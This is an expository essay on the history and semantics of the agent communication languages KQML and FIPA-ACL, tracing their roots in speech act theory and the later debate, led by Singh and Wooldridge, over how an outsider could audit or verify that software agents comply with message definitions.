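# Lessons from KQML and FIPA-ACL for agent protocols that can be audited

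## What was an agent communication language?

An agent communication language is a standard set of message types, with defined meanings, that programs from different makers use to communicate. These programs, called software agents, run continuously, act for a person or organisation (their principal) and can decline requests from other programs. Artificial intelligence researchers designed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, in the early 1990s, and it became the first such language to find substantial use beyond its developers. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a consortium in which telephone companies played a large part, issued a second one, FIPA-ACL, in 1997. Both groups took their central idea from the philosophers of language J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had argued that people do things, such as promising or ordering, by speaking.

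### What a procedure call leaves out

Suppose that one program manages an investor's shares and needs the price of IBM stock, which another program holds. Around 1990, the first program would usually get it through a remote procedure call. It names a procedure on the other machine, passes it the argument "IBM" and receives a number, say 14. This works well when one team wrote both programs, because the team knows that the procedure exists, what the argument must look like and what currency the answer is in. The call doesn't have to include any of that. It also doesn't specify what kind of statement the number is. The number could be the price of the last trade, an estimate, or an offer by the second program's owner to sell at that price, and an investor would want to know which before acting on it.

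In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) wrote that agents need to ask and inform, request services, find other agents that can help, and monitor values as they change. They thought a simple remote procedure call could not provide all of this among independently built programs. Messages in an agent communication language carry propositions, rules and actions, whereas earlier systems passed data objects with no meaning attached. The sender describes the state of affairs it wants, and the receiver finds the procedure that produces it.

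### Speech acts

A speech act is something a speaker does by saying it, such as asserting, requesting or promising. Austin brought the idea to prominence with *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), and Searle systematised it. The theory distinguishes an utterance's content from its force, which is the act the speaker performs with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates this with three sentences, "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three have the same content, that the door is shut, but the speaker asks about it in the first, orders it in the second and asserts it in the third. Searle wrote this as F(p), where F is the force and p is the propositional content. A software designer can apply this formula almost directly by putting F in a label at the head of a message and p in the body.

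The act is also distinct from its consequences. Labrou and Finin's *A semantics approach for KQML* applies Austin's three-way division to "I order you to shut the door". The words are the locution, the order the speaker gives with them is the illocution, and the hearer's shutting the door, if that happens, is the perlocution. A standard can define what counts as an order but cannot make the receiver obey it.

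Austin also described how speech acts go wrong. A bystander who tries to name a ship fails because he lacks the authority. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise, though an insincere one. This second case matters for machines because it means a hearer can hold a speaker to a promise without knowing what the speaker had in mind. But the theory also ties each speech act to the state of mind it expresses, such as a belief for an assertion or an intention for a promise. The designers of the agent languages used these states of mind to define their messages.

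Austin proposed five categories of speech act. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle found the principles behind them unclear, since the verb "describe" appeared in two categories, and proposed five of his own: assertives, directives, commissives, expressives and declaratives. For programs that act on behalf of others, it helps to list permissions and prohibitions separately, which makes seven.

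| Class | What the sender does | Example between trading agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | States that something is so | "IBM last traded at 14." |
| Directive | Requests an action or an answer | "Sell 100 shares." |
| Commissive | Takes on a course of action | "I will sell you 100 shares at 14 until noon." |
| Permissive | Allows the receiver to act | "You may trade on this account." |
| Prohibitive | Forbids the receiver to act | "You may not trade on margin." |
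| Declarative | Brings something about by the message itself | "I appoint you my broker." |
| Expressive | Conveys an attitude or evaluation | "I am satisfied with your service." |

In effect, KQML and FIPA-ACL had primitives for only the first two classes. This gap is serious for commerce, which depends on promises, and for any arrangement in which one party authorizes another to act.

### The Knowledge Sharing Effort

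KQML came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a project that began with knowledge-based systems rather than agents. These systems are programs that reason over a store of facts and rules about a domain such as electronics diagnosis, and companies and laboratories built many of them in the 1980s. Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991) complained in *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* that developers built the store from scratch for almost every new system, and that the cost would become prohibitive as systems grew. The US defence research agency DARPA started the project around 1990 to let systems reuse each other's knowledge, and funded it together with the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the National Science Foundation and the Corporation for National Research Initiatives.

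The project had four working groups, one for each obstacle to sharing that its founders had identified. One group worked on translation between different notations for knowledge and produced the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), a form of predicate logic. Another tried to remove needless differences between dialects of the same notation. A third dealt with differences in vocabulary. For example, one knowledge base might divide objects into physical and abstract ones, while another divided them into decomposable objects, non-decomposable objects, conscious beings and non-conscious things. Nobody could merge the two without knowing how the terms corresponded. The remedy was an ontology, a shared, explicit list of a domain's terms and how they relate.

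The External Interfaces Working Group worked on the remaining obstacle, which was that systems had no agreed way to query one another. It proposed KQML, which Neches and colleagues hoped would become for knowledge-based systems what SQL, the standard query language, had become for databases. Two trial systems shaped the design. One linked planning and scheduling programs for DARPA, and the other linked engineering tools in the Palo Alto area that were jointly designing an electromechanical device. In both, the programs' builders wanted the joint work to succeed.

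### How KQML worked

*Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) makes the simplifying assumption that each agent appears to the others as if it managed a store of sentences, its "virtual knowledge base", however it is actually implemented. Some of these sentences are beliefs about the world and others are goals. Other agents can ask what the store contains, describe their own stores, or request changes.

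A message is a list in parentheses. It opens with the performative, the label that names the speech act, followed by named fields in any order. In philosophy, a performative is a sentence such as "I hereby resign". KQML's designers extended the word to cover every message type, which drew objections, and FIPA uses the term "communicative act" instead. Descriptions of KQML usually sort the fields into three layers. The content layer holds the body of the message, the message layer names the speech act and how to read the body, and the communication layer holds the delivery details. In the version given by Labrou and colleagues, an agent named joe sends the stock-price question to one named stock-server.

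| Field | Question | Reply | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| performative | ask-one | tell | message |
| :sender | joe | stock-server | communication |
| :receiver | stock-server | joe | communication |
| :content | (PRICE IBM ?price) | (PRICE IBM 14) | content |
| :reply-with | ibm-stock | (absent) | communication |
| :in-reply-to | (absent) | ibm-stock | communication |
| :language | LPROLOG | LPROLOG | message |
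| :ontology | NYSE-TICKS | NYSE-TICKS | message |

The performative ask-one means that the sender wants one of the receiver's answers to a question; ask-all would request every answer. The question is in the content field, where ?price is a variable for the receiver to fill in. The :language field names the content language, the notation in which the content is written, here LPROLOG. It could also have been KIF or SQL, because KQML software does not interpret the content and only needs to find where it ends. The :ontology field names the vocabulary, and a good definition of PRICE in NYSE-TICKS would settle whether the number is a last trade or an offer. With :reply-with, joe labels the question ibm-stock and signals that it expects an answer. If joe had left this field out, stock-server could have assumed that no reply was necessary.

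In its reply, stock-server returns the sentence with 14 in place of the variable. It also copies the label into :in-reply-to so that joe can match the answer to the question when many queries are outstanding. The performative is now tell, which Finin and colleagues define to mean that the sentence is in the sender's virtual knowledge base. Read strictly, the reply describes what stock-server has in its store, and only indirectly the New York Stock Exchange. The server would have sent sorry if it had understood the question but had no answer, and error if it had found the message malformed.

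The 1993 specification reserves 41 performatives in its summary table. They cover questions and answers, insertions and deletions in another agent's store, subscriptions to later changes, and the routing of messages. An agent could choose to support only one or two of them, and a community of agents could add new ones if its members agreed on their meaning, but any agent that used a reserved name had to use it in the standard way. None of the 41 is a promise in its own right. The closest thing to one is an optional field, :force, with which a sender can mark a message as permanent and so guarantee never to deny it later. The field was meant only to spare the receiver from having to track facts that might change. Labrou and Finin later classified eight performatives by type of act and found that all were assertives or directives except the marker for the end of a series of answers, which they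 called a declarative.

All this assumes that joe knows of stock-server. For agents that do not know whom to ask, KQML provides agents called facilitators. They keep registries, forward messages, translate, and match questions to agents that can answer them. Stock-server would first advertise to a facilitator the kinds of question it can process. Joe could then use recommend-one to ask the facilitator for the name of a suitable agent, broker-one to ask it to obtain the answer, or recruit-one to ask it to get another agent to respond. These services were popular with programmers, and Labrou and colleagues report that users wanted them in FIPA's language too.

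### FIPA-ACL

FIPA began in Geneva in 1996 and ratified its first specifications in October 1997. Aparicio, Chiariglione and colleagues, who came from IBM, Siemens, Fujitsu, British Telecom's laboratories and other member organisations, explain in *FIPA* why telephone companies wanted it. A long-distance connection crosses several countries and several suppliers' equipment, and the companies expected to use software to negotiate the price of capacity with each other in real time. FIPA's language keeps KQML's separation of act and content. It also uses KQML's syntax, which FIPA adopted in place of an earlier one to make it easier for KQML users to switch. The library of communicative acts that FIPA (2002) approved as a standard contains 22 acts, including inform, request, agree, refuse, propose and failure, and only not-understood is compulsory for every agent. Four of the acts, inform, request,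 confirm and disconfirm, are primitives, and the library derives the rest from them. Even agree, which looks like a promise, is defined as an inform about what the sender intends. FIPA also standardised interaction protocols, which are rules for which messages may follow which in a given kind of exchange. In the contract net, for example, a manager agent calls for proposals to do a task, contractors send bids or refuse, the manager accepts or rejects each bid, and the winning contractor later reports success or failure. Other protocols covered simple requests and several kinds of auction.

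### Open systems and two tests

The telephone companies' plan calls for an open system, in which different parties build and run the agents and cannot inspect each other's code. KQML's designers had allowed for this in principle. Finin and colleagues noted that autonomous agents may have conflicting agendas, so they defined each message by constraints on its sender and left the receiver free to choose its response. In an open system, however, a third party such as an auditor, regulator or court will eventually have to investigate a dispute. A protocol is overseeable if such an outsider can audit its messages to reconstruct what the agents said to each other, and can check whether each agent kept the commitments it made in them.

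The stock-price exchange can be reconstructed fairly well. Anyone with both messages, a manual for LPROLOG and a copy of the NYSE-TICKS ontology can work out who asked what and which answer belonged to which question. The exchange is weaker on identity. Labrou and Finin observed in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* that a name such as joe gives no network address and makes sense only within a naming scheme that the message does not identify. The reserved fields of 1993 also include none for a signature or a time, so an auditor could not show that stock-server really sent the reply or when the price was 14. The second test does not apply here, since neither agent promised anything.

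An example in FIPA's library contains a promise, at least in the everyday sense. One agent asks another to deliver a specific box to a specific location, and the second agrees, adding that the job has low priority. The two messages record who is to deliver what, and where, but they give no deadline. If the box is still undelivered a month later, an auditor cannot tell from the messages whether the second agent has broken its promise or just hasn't made the delivery yet.

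## How did the FIPA standard define what a message means?

FIPA defined every act in its library by what the sender must believe or intend and by what the sender hopes to bring about, an approach called mentalistic semantics. For example, FIPA treats agree as a kind of inform, so an agent that agrees to deliver a box uses the message correctly if it intends to deliver the box, and it gets the result it wanted if the other agent comes to believe it has that intention. FIPA wrote its version of this semantics in a formal logic that came from a French system for talking to telephone callers.

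### From a theory of intention to Arcol

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) set out principles for how a rational agent balances its beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. A central question was when an agent may drop a goal. Someone who intends to catch a train doesn't give up because a more pleasant idea comes along, but does give up once the train has left. In the logic that FIPA later used, such a goal is a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never can.

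David Sadek developed a similar logic in a 1991 thesis at the University of Rennes. He and his colleagues at France Télécom's research centre in Lannion then used it to build a dialogue system called Artimis. *ARTIMIS* (Sadek, Bretier and Panaget, 1997) describes the system's core as a set of general axioms about rational behaviour, communication and cooperation, which a purpose-built reasoning engine interprets. France Télécom demonstrated the system on a directory of the voice services its customers could call. According to *A topic-based framework for rational interaction* (Herzig and Longin, 2000), systems of this kind could hold cooperative conversations in natural language in real time.

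Artimis expressed its communicative acts in a language called Arcol. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget submitted Arcol as a candidate for the standard, and FIPA chose it. *Artimis Rational Dialogue Agent Technology* (Sadek, 2005) credits Arcol with both the formalism and the semantics of FIPA-ACL.

### The Semantic Language

The logic itself is called the Semantic Language, or SL. Its main operators are these:

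| Notation | Reading |
|---|---|
| B_i p | Agent i believes p. |
| U_i p | Agent i is not certain of p but thinks it more likely than not. |
| C_i p | Agent i desires that p hold now. |
| PG_i p | Agent i has p as a persistent goal. |
| I_i p | Agent i intends to bring about p. |
| Done(a) | Action a has just taken place. |
| Agent(j, a) | Agent j is the only one that ever performs a. |

The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". The abbreviation Bif_j φ means that j either believes φ or believes ¬φ. Uif_j φ means that j thinks one of φ and ¬φ is more likely than the other but isn't certain.

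FIPA takes belief, uncertainty and desire as basic and defines a persistent goal in terms of them. An intention is a persistent goal that leads the agent to act. For belief, FIPA uses a standard logic of possible worlds, in which an agent believes whatever is true in every state of affairs that it considers possible. Such an agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, never holds contradictory beliefs, and is always right about its own state of mind. Real programs can't do all this, but FIPA reads B_i p as saying that the agent "implicitly" believes p, so its beliefs can include consequences that it has not had time to work out.

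### Inform

Each definition has two parts. The feasibility precondition (FP) lists what must hold for the sender to perform the act. The rational effect (RE) is the result for which an agent would choose it. For agent i informing agent j that φ, they are:

FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

RE: B_j φ

FIPA's example is a message that it is raining, so let φ be "it is raining". The first part of the precondition, B_i φ, requires the sender to believe that it is raining. The rest, ¬B_i and the brackets after it, requires that the sender not believe that the receiver has already made up its mind about the rain or leans one way. The effect, B_j φ, is that the receiver believes it is raining.

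A sender that has no idea what the receiver thinks satisfies the second clause, so it doesn't have to find out. The plain-language summary of Arcol that Sadek and colleagues submitted was stricter, requiring the sender to believe that the receiver did not believe φ. FIPA's formula also simplifies the full theoretical version, which has infinitely many clauses about what i believes that j believes that i believes, and so on.

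One reason for the second clause is relevance, because an agent has no need to tell others what they already know. The other is tidiness. In an earlier version of the definition, Sadek and colleagues required only that the sender not think the receiver already believed φ. They then narrowed it so that inform would never overlap with two other acts, confirm and disconfirm. For an agent that believes it is raining, the final definitions work out as follows:

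| What the sender thinks about the receiver | Act open to the sender |
|---|---|
| It has no opinion, or the sender has no idea | inform that it is raining |
| It thinks rain more likely than not | confirm that it is raining |
| It thinks the weather is probably or certainly dry | disconfirm that it is dry |
| It already believes that it is raining | none |
| It has made up its mind, but the sender doesn't know which way | none |

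The narrowing has an odd side effect, shown in the last row. If a sender knows that the receiver has consulted another weather service, but not what the receiver concluded, the sender has no act for saying that it is raining.

### Request

FIPA illustrates requests with Harry, who wants to have a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. Let i be Harry, j be Sally, and a the action of Sally telling Harry whether it is raining. The main text of the FIPA library defines the request like this:

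FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)

RE: Done(a)

The expression FP(a)[i\j] stands for the preconditions of the requested action that concern the sender's state of mind. Sally can properly inform Harry only if she doesn't think he has an opinion about the rain, so Harry must in fact have none. If he already suspects it is raining, he should ask her to confirm or disconfirm it instead. B_i Agent(j, a) means Harry believes Sally is the one who would tell him. The last clause, ¬B_i I_j Done(a), means he doesn't already believe she intends to tell him. The effect of the request is that Sally has told him.

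The annex to the same document defines request again, but with B_i ¬PG_j Done(a) as the last clause. Under this definition, Harry must believe that Sally does not have a persistent goal of telling him. If he doesn't know what Sally's goals are, he can ask under the main text but not under the annex. FIPA declared both parts binding, so a developer who followed one could violate the other.

### Repeating an agreed price

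FIPA's definition of inform rules out the ordinary business practice of closing a negotiation by repeating the agreed price. Once a buyer and a seller have agreed on $5, for example, the buyer cannot use inform to tell the seller "the price is $5."

Let φ be "the price is $5". The buyer (i) believes φ, so B_i φ holds. Because the two have just agreed, the buyer also believes that the seller (j) believes φ, so B_i B_j φ holds. Bif_j φ means that the seller believes either φ or its negation, so B_i Bif_j φ holds too. This violates the clause ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ) in the precondition of inform, so the buyer cannot use inform to restate the price. The buyer cannot use confirm either, because it requires the buyer to think that the seller is unsure, and disconfirm would require the seller to doubt the price. The buyer also cannot repeat an earlier acceptance, because FIPA defines accept-proposal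 as a kind of inform with the same clause.

The clause makes sense for an agent that speaks only to change what others believe. Sadek and colleagues write that an agent in Arcol cannot intend a communicative act for any reason other than its rational effect. But the buyer restates the agreed terms to put them on record. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) lists confirming a previous arrangement among the situations where a fixed meaning for each act is likely to fail. The closing restatement might be the most useful message in the log for an auditor.

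### KQML's tell

KQML had begun with definitions in English. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, later gave its performatives formal conditions, also in terms of mental states. For agent A telling agent B that X, the conditions compare with FIPA's inform as follows:

| | FIPA's inform | KQML's tell |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's own belief | B_i φ | Bel(A, X) |
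| Sender's view of the receiver | ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ) | Know(A, Want(B, Know(B, S))) |
| Receiver's own state | no condition | Int(B, Know(B, S)) |
| Intended result | B_j φ | Know(B, Bel(A, X)) |

S stands for the answer to B's question of whether A believes X. (The published formula has B's belief here instead of A's, which looks like a mistake, since the matching definition of a question refers to the other agent's belief.) Before telling B that it is raining, A must believe it and must know that B wants to hear what A believes. B must also intend to find out. Afterwards B knows that A believes it is raining, but B need not believe it too.

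So a FIPA sender may not tell the receiver what it already knows, and a KQML sender may not offer information that nobody requested. Under KQML's rule, a weather agent could not warn of a storm unless somebody had asked. Labrou and Finin saw this problem and suggested an extra performative, proactive-tell, which requires only that the sender believes X. With proactive-tell, the buyer could repeat the price.

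The two languages also differ in how much logic they build in. Labrou and Finin gave KQML no formal theory of belief, desire or intention, because they doubted that any one theory would suit all agents. They accepted that this limits what agents can infer. If A tells B that X, and later that X implies Y, B can conclude that A believes Y under FIPA's logic of belief, but not from KQML's semantics alone.

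### What the sender answers for

Harry cannot assume that Sally will answer because, as FIPA points out, she is independent and may be busy elsewhere. Likewise, an agent may choose any act in the library for its rational effect, but it cannot count on that effect following.

Conformance therefore doesn't depend on the rational effect. Labrou and colleagues explain that an agent conforms if the feasibility precondition holds when it sends the message, whatever happens afterwards. An inform can conform even if nobody believes it, but a true inform doesn't conform if the sender didn't believe it.

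This matters most for promises. An agent that sincerely agrees to deliver a box and then never delivers it has still used *agree* correctly, because correct use depends only on the sender's mental state when it sends the message. FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing for that mental state.

### Definitions to plan with

France Télécom had good reason to define messages this way, because a program that can reason about each act's preconditions and effects can work out for itself what to say. Sadek and colleagues show how a program can arrive at a question in this way. Suppose it wants to know whether it is raining and believes that another agent knows. It looks for an act with the effect it wants and finds that the other agent could inform it. A request would get the other agent to do so, so the program checks the request's preconditions, finds that they hold, and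 asks. No programmer has to script the exchange. The narrow definition of inform also helps, because the program never has to choose between two permitted acts with the same effect.

The definitions are also useful to the receiver. An agent that receives a question can infer what the sender doesn't know and what it wants to find out, and can plan a helpful answer. Sadek and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant looking for a double room with a bathtub and satellite television for under 300 francs. A hotel agent that answers only the literal question says it has none. The assistant might then have to ask up to nine more questions, one for each combination of television and bathroom that its user would accept. A cooperative hotel agent explains which conditions can't be met together, and might add that it has a double room with a bathtub and ordinary television for 450 francs.

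Arcol was also more precise than KQML. KQML's 1993 specification described its performatives in English, and Sadek and colleagues easily found ambiguities. For example, an agent that sends deny about an earlier tell might mean that it never sent the tell or that it doesn't believe the content. A delete-all whose pattern matches everything could oblige the receiver to erase its whole knowledge base, including the rules it reasons with. Arcol replaced many special-purpose performatives with combinations of a few well-defined acts. KQML's tell became an inform that the sender believes p, and insert, which asks the receiver to add p to its store, became an inform that the sender intends the receiver to believe p.

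These strengths were probably decisive for a telephone dialogue system. France Télécom built the program, wrote its axioms and wanted its callers to get what they asked for. The hotel agent's goal is also to let a room. But agents built by different companies have no common designer, and their interests may conflict.

### Sincerity and cooperation

The precondition B_i φ means that no agent can lie and still use inform correctly. In a footnote, FIPA concedes that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, and puts such cases outside the scope of the standard. Under one axiom of the underlying logic, any agent that observes a communicative act believes that the act's lasting preconditions hold. FIPA writes only that the observer is "entitled" to believe this, but in the formula it always does. Taken literally, the axiom means that a receiver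 told that it is raining must believe that the sender thinks so, even if the receiver doubts that it is raining.

Poslad calls the assumption of sincerity unrealistic for electronic commerce. It can fail in bargaining even when nobody lies outright, because a buyer may open with a low bid while being prepared to pay more. FIPA remarks that negotiating parties "may not unequivocally intend their opening bids", but it left the point as a note for future extension, even though the standard uses of its library include auctions and calls for bids.

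Since no message definition obliges a receiver to respond, Sadek and colleagues proposed a separate rule, the minimal cooperativeness protocol. An agent that recognises another's intention must adopt it as its own unless it has some objection. Without such a rule, they wrote, an agent that understood a question perfectly would not have to react to it. The rule suits a hotel agent and its customer, but competitors could object so often that it would rarely bind them.

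### One theory for every agent

In February 1997, members of the KQML group commented on FIPA's draft specification. Among other things, they asked which of the several versions of inform, all within two pages, was final. They also asked why the draft left the meaning of the operators for uncertainty, desire and intention to Sadek's thesis, which is in French. The 2002 standard briefly explains each operator but still refers readers to the thesis for the details of the logic.

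The group also questioned what an agent could be expected to know. They asked how an agent that wanted to ask a question could establish that the other agent had no persistent goal of answering it. The 2002 annex still contains this clause. They also wondered whether an agent could send the same inform twice if, after the first time, it believed that the receiver believed the content. A ban on repetition seemed reasonable to them if all agents followed the same theory, but not every agent would.

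Their main objection was that FIPA had built a theory of agency into the meaning of the messages. To save memory, a programmer might design an agent that holds only a fixed number of goals and drops the most recent ones when it runs out of room. If the agent agrees to deliver a box when its list is already full, it drops that goal without having delivered the box or come to believe that it can't. By FIPA's definition the goal was never persistent, so the agent never had the intention that an agree message requires.

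The group also considered an agent that controls a few devices and never gives up on an instruction, even an impossible one. FIPA's persistent goals have an escape clause that lets an agent drop a goal it believes is impossible. This agent has no such clause, which raises the question of whether its programmer would have to work out if it still counted as a FIPA agent. The escape clause is also a problem because it doesn't specify how good an agent's reasons must be. A very pessimistic agent could agree to deliver the box, quickly conclude that delivery was impossible and drop the goal, all without violating the definition.

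FIPA's standard partly answers this by describing the model of beliefs and intentions as a way of grounding meanings, not as a proposed architecture. An agent's goals could be explicit data structures or implicit in the call stack of a simple Java program, so developers don't have to build a reasoning engine like the one in Artimis. This doesn't help with the agent that runs out of room for goals, however, because its behaviour departs from the theory however the goals are stored.

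The KQML group advised FIPA to adopt a less ambitious language that put fewer constraints on agents and could develop as people used it. Nobody yet had much experience with agents in large, important applications, and users would have to live with the standard for some time. The group cited Richard Gabriel's essay on why the programming language Lisp, whose designers tried to do the right thing, had lost out to the cruder C, an outcome he summed up as "worse is better". FIPA kept the formal approach. Under the 2001 version of its library, anyone proposing a new communicative act still had to supply a formal model of it in SL, including its preconditions and rational effect.

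## Why could no one check whether an agent complied?

An agent complies with FIPA's definition of inform if it believes what it states and doesn't think the receiver already has an opinion about it. To check this, an outsider has to find out what the agent believes, and in the late 1990s nobody knew how to do that for an ordinary program. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) credits the computer scientists Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge with pointing this out in 1998. Singh concluded that a standard should define messages by their public effects, such as the commitments they create. Wooldridge looked for a substitute for belief that a verifier could find in a program's code.

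### Avi and the rain

Singh argued that an agent communication language needs a compliance test. Companies adopt a standard so that agents from different makers can work together, and when an exchange breaks down, they need to know whose agent is at fault. He considered a standard useless if nobody could determine that.

He then imagined an agent, Avi, sending another agent, Bob, an inform message with the content that it is raining. Avi has complied only if it believes that it is raining. A tester with Avi's complete source code would find variables, tests and instructions, perhaps including a variable called w with the value 1. The tester could not determine from the code whether this amounts to a belief about the weather.

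The standard could require every agent to keep a list called "beliefs", and count Avi as believing it is raining only if the word "raining" is on it. This rule would exclude most practical agents, which keep no such list, although the language was meant to connect agents built in different ways. The list is also an unreliable guide to belief where it exists, because two agents with identical lists can act differently if the rest of their code differs. If one closes a greenhouse roof whenever "raining" is on its list and the other never reads its list, it would be odd to say that both believe it is raining.

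Without a required label, people can still describe a program in terms of beliefs and intentions whenever they find it useful, which is called the intentional stance. This can help a designer plan an agent, but it allows several descriptions of the same program. Avi's designer can say that w = 1 means Avi believes it is raining, while a critic can say it only means a sensor is wet. Both descriptions fit the code, so whether Avi complies depends on which one its designer chooses. Singh remarked that on this view a programmer could make any agent compliant by inserting a comment that the program is correct.

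The other messages are no easier to test. For example, if Avi requests that Bob make it rain, a tester would have to establish whether Avi believes Bob can.

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) also explained how mental states had come into the definitions. Artificial intelligence researchers had adopted speech act theory to help computers understand human language. A human hearer often has to work out the speaker's intention to know whether a speech act has occurred, for instance whether someone who raises an arm is signalling or exercising. Programs don't have this difficulty, because the performative at the head of the message names the act. Singh accepted that designers could use beliefs and intentions to build their own agents, as France Télécom did, but he objected to using them to test whether other people's agents complied.

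### The conformance problem

*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) defines the problem more formally as deciding whether a given program respects the defined semantics of a communication language whenever it sends a message in that language. Checking the syntax is trivial, since a short program can find a missing parenthesis.

The word "whenever" makes the task hard. A program might send inform from a dozen places in its code and reach each one with thousands of combinations of variable values. A few test runs can't cover them all, so the verifier needs a proof.

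Wooldridge saw that checking whether an agent complies is an ordinary problem of program verification. To show that a program never divides by zero, a verifier goes through every division in the code and proves that the divisor can't be zero when the program gets there. No method can settle such questions for every possible program, but verifiers often succeed with a particular one. A message's precondition can be treated the same way. For inform, the verifier goes through every instruction that sends an inform message and proves that the agent believes the content at that point.

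A verifier gets stuck immediately on FIPA's definitions, because nobody specified which states of a program make "Avi believes that it is raining" true. A statement like "the divisor is zero" is easier to check because it describes the value of a variable. FIPA's logic defines an agent's beliefs by the states of affairs that the agent considers possible, but it has no rule for finding those states of affairs from a program. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) calls this the problem of computational grounding.

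### Access and cost

Even with an agreed link between program states and beliefs, an outsider would still need access to the code. As Singh pointed out, the agents in an open system serve different interests. Their makers therefore have reasons to keep secrets from each other. For example, some telephone companies planned to let software negotiate the price of capacity. A buyer's program would probably contain the highest price its owner would pay, and the owner would be unlikely to show that to the seller.

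An outsider without the code has only the messages, which can occasionally expose a lie. If Avi informs Bob that it is raining and at the same moment informs a third agent that it is dry, at least one of the messages breaks the rule, because FIPA's logic does not allow contradictory beliefs. If the two messages are an hour apart, Avi's belief may have changed. An agent that tells everyone the same lie produces no contradiction. Singh concluded that agents in open environments cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere.

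The remaining obstacle was that the logic was hard to implement. Labrou and colleagues pointed out that logics combining belief, desire and intention had no complete set of axioms, and that many were non-computable or had no efficient implementation. A system built on one would differ substantially from the theory, probably in unpredictable ways.

Removing one of these obstacles does little to remove the others. A faster computer would reduce the time a proof takes, but it wouldn't settle what counts as a belief. Even if a court ordered Avi's owner to hand over the code, the court's expert would not know what to look for in it.

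### What a program can know

Wooldridge replaced belief with a concept of knowledge that computer scientists already used to analyse distributed systems. It is based on an agent's local state, which is the agent's current place in its program and the values of its variables. If the agent has the same local state in two situations, it can't tell them apart. The agent knows φ if φ holds in every situation that it can't tell apart from the actual one. In symbols, K_i φ holds in situation g if φ holds in every situation g′ such that g ~_i g′, where g ~_i g′ means that agent i has the same local state in g and g′.

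Suppose that Avi has one variable, s, which is 1 when a moisture sensor is wet and 0 when it is dry. A second variable, r, is outside Avi's program and is 1 when it is raining. Avi informs Bob that it is raining if s = 1, and that it is not raining if s = 0. What Avi knows depends on which combinations of s and r can occur:

| Surroundings | Possible situations (s, r) | Avi knows, when s = 1 | Avi knows, when s = 0 |
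|---|---|---|---|
| Only rain wets the sensor | (1, 1), (0, 0) | that it is raining | that it is not raining |
| A sprinkler can also wet it | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) | neither | that it is not raining |

With the sprinkler in place, s = 1 can occur on a rainy day or a dry one, so Avi doesn't know that it is raining and is not allowed to inform Bob that it is. Avi is still allowed to inform Bob that it is not raining. Avi's program is the same in both rows, so the verifier can't tell from the program alone whether Avi complied. Wooldridge derives the possible situations from the programs of all the agents in the system. In this example, someone would also have to include the sprinkler.

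Knowledge in this sense differs from belief in two ways. First, it can't be false, because the actual situation is always among those that the agent can't tell apart from it. An agent that is honestly mistaken about the rain complies with FIPA's definition but not with Wooldridge's. Second, it includes facts that the agent can't work out. A program that has the number 91 in a variable knows that the number is divisible by 7, even if it contains no code for division. That would be a strange account of a mind, but it gives the verifier a definite answer, because any two people who have the programs and apply the definition correctly will agree on what Avi knows, whatever comments its designer has written.

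### Wooldridge's four performatives

Wooldridge built a small language on this concept as a proof of concept, and did not propose it as a standard. It has four performatives. For a message from agent i to agent j, the conditions are:

| Message | Condition on the sender | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| inform(φ) | i knows φ | j comes to know φ |
| ask-whether(φ) | i doesn't know whether φ is true | j informs i that φ is true, that it is false, or that j doesn't know |
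| commit(α, φ) | i knows that it will do α before φ becomes true | j comes to know this |
| refrain(α, φ) | i knows that it won't do α until φ becomes true | j comes to know this |

Under Wooldridge's rules, as in FIPA's standard, conformance depends only on the sender's condition. Wooldridge left out FIPA's clause about the receiver's opinion, so the buyer from the earlier example can close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price.

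The last two performatives are promises, which KQML and FIPA-ACL lacked as primitives. To commit to an action, an agent must know that it will perform it. Since knowledge can't be false, a program conforms only if it keeps the promise in every possible run. The agent that sincerely agreed to deliver a box and never did would therefore fail Wooldridge's test, although it passed FIPA's. But few agents could promise anything that depends on the outside world. A delivery agent whose van might break down doesn't know that it will deliver the box, so it can't properly commit to doing so.

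Wooldridge's formula for commit also doesn't match his commentary on it. He says that if φ never becomes true, the sender may never perform α. The formula is K_i ¬(¬do_i(α) W φ), where do_i(α) means that i performs α, and p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. The formula therefore excludes the case in which the sender never acts. Under the formula, an agent that commits to paying before a certain customer complains has to pay even if the customer never complains.

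Wooldridge tested the definitions on an eight-line program with one variable, x. The program sets x to 5 and promises not to inform agent j that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. It then repeatedly adds 1 to x and, once x is greater than 6, informs j of this. A program always knows the values of its own variables, and x first exceeds 6 when it reaches 7, so the final message is properly sent and the promise is kept. The program also contains an instruction to inform j that x is not 5, but it would reach that instruction only if x were not 5, so it never does. Wooldridge describes the full proof as straightforward but somewhat lengthy. Agents that run telephone networks or trade shares would need far longer proofs.

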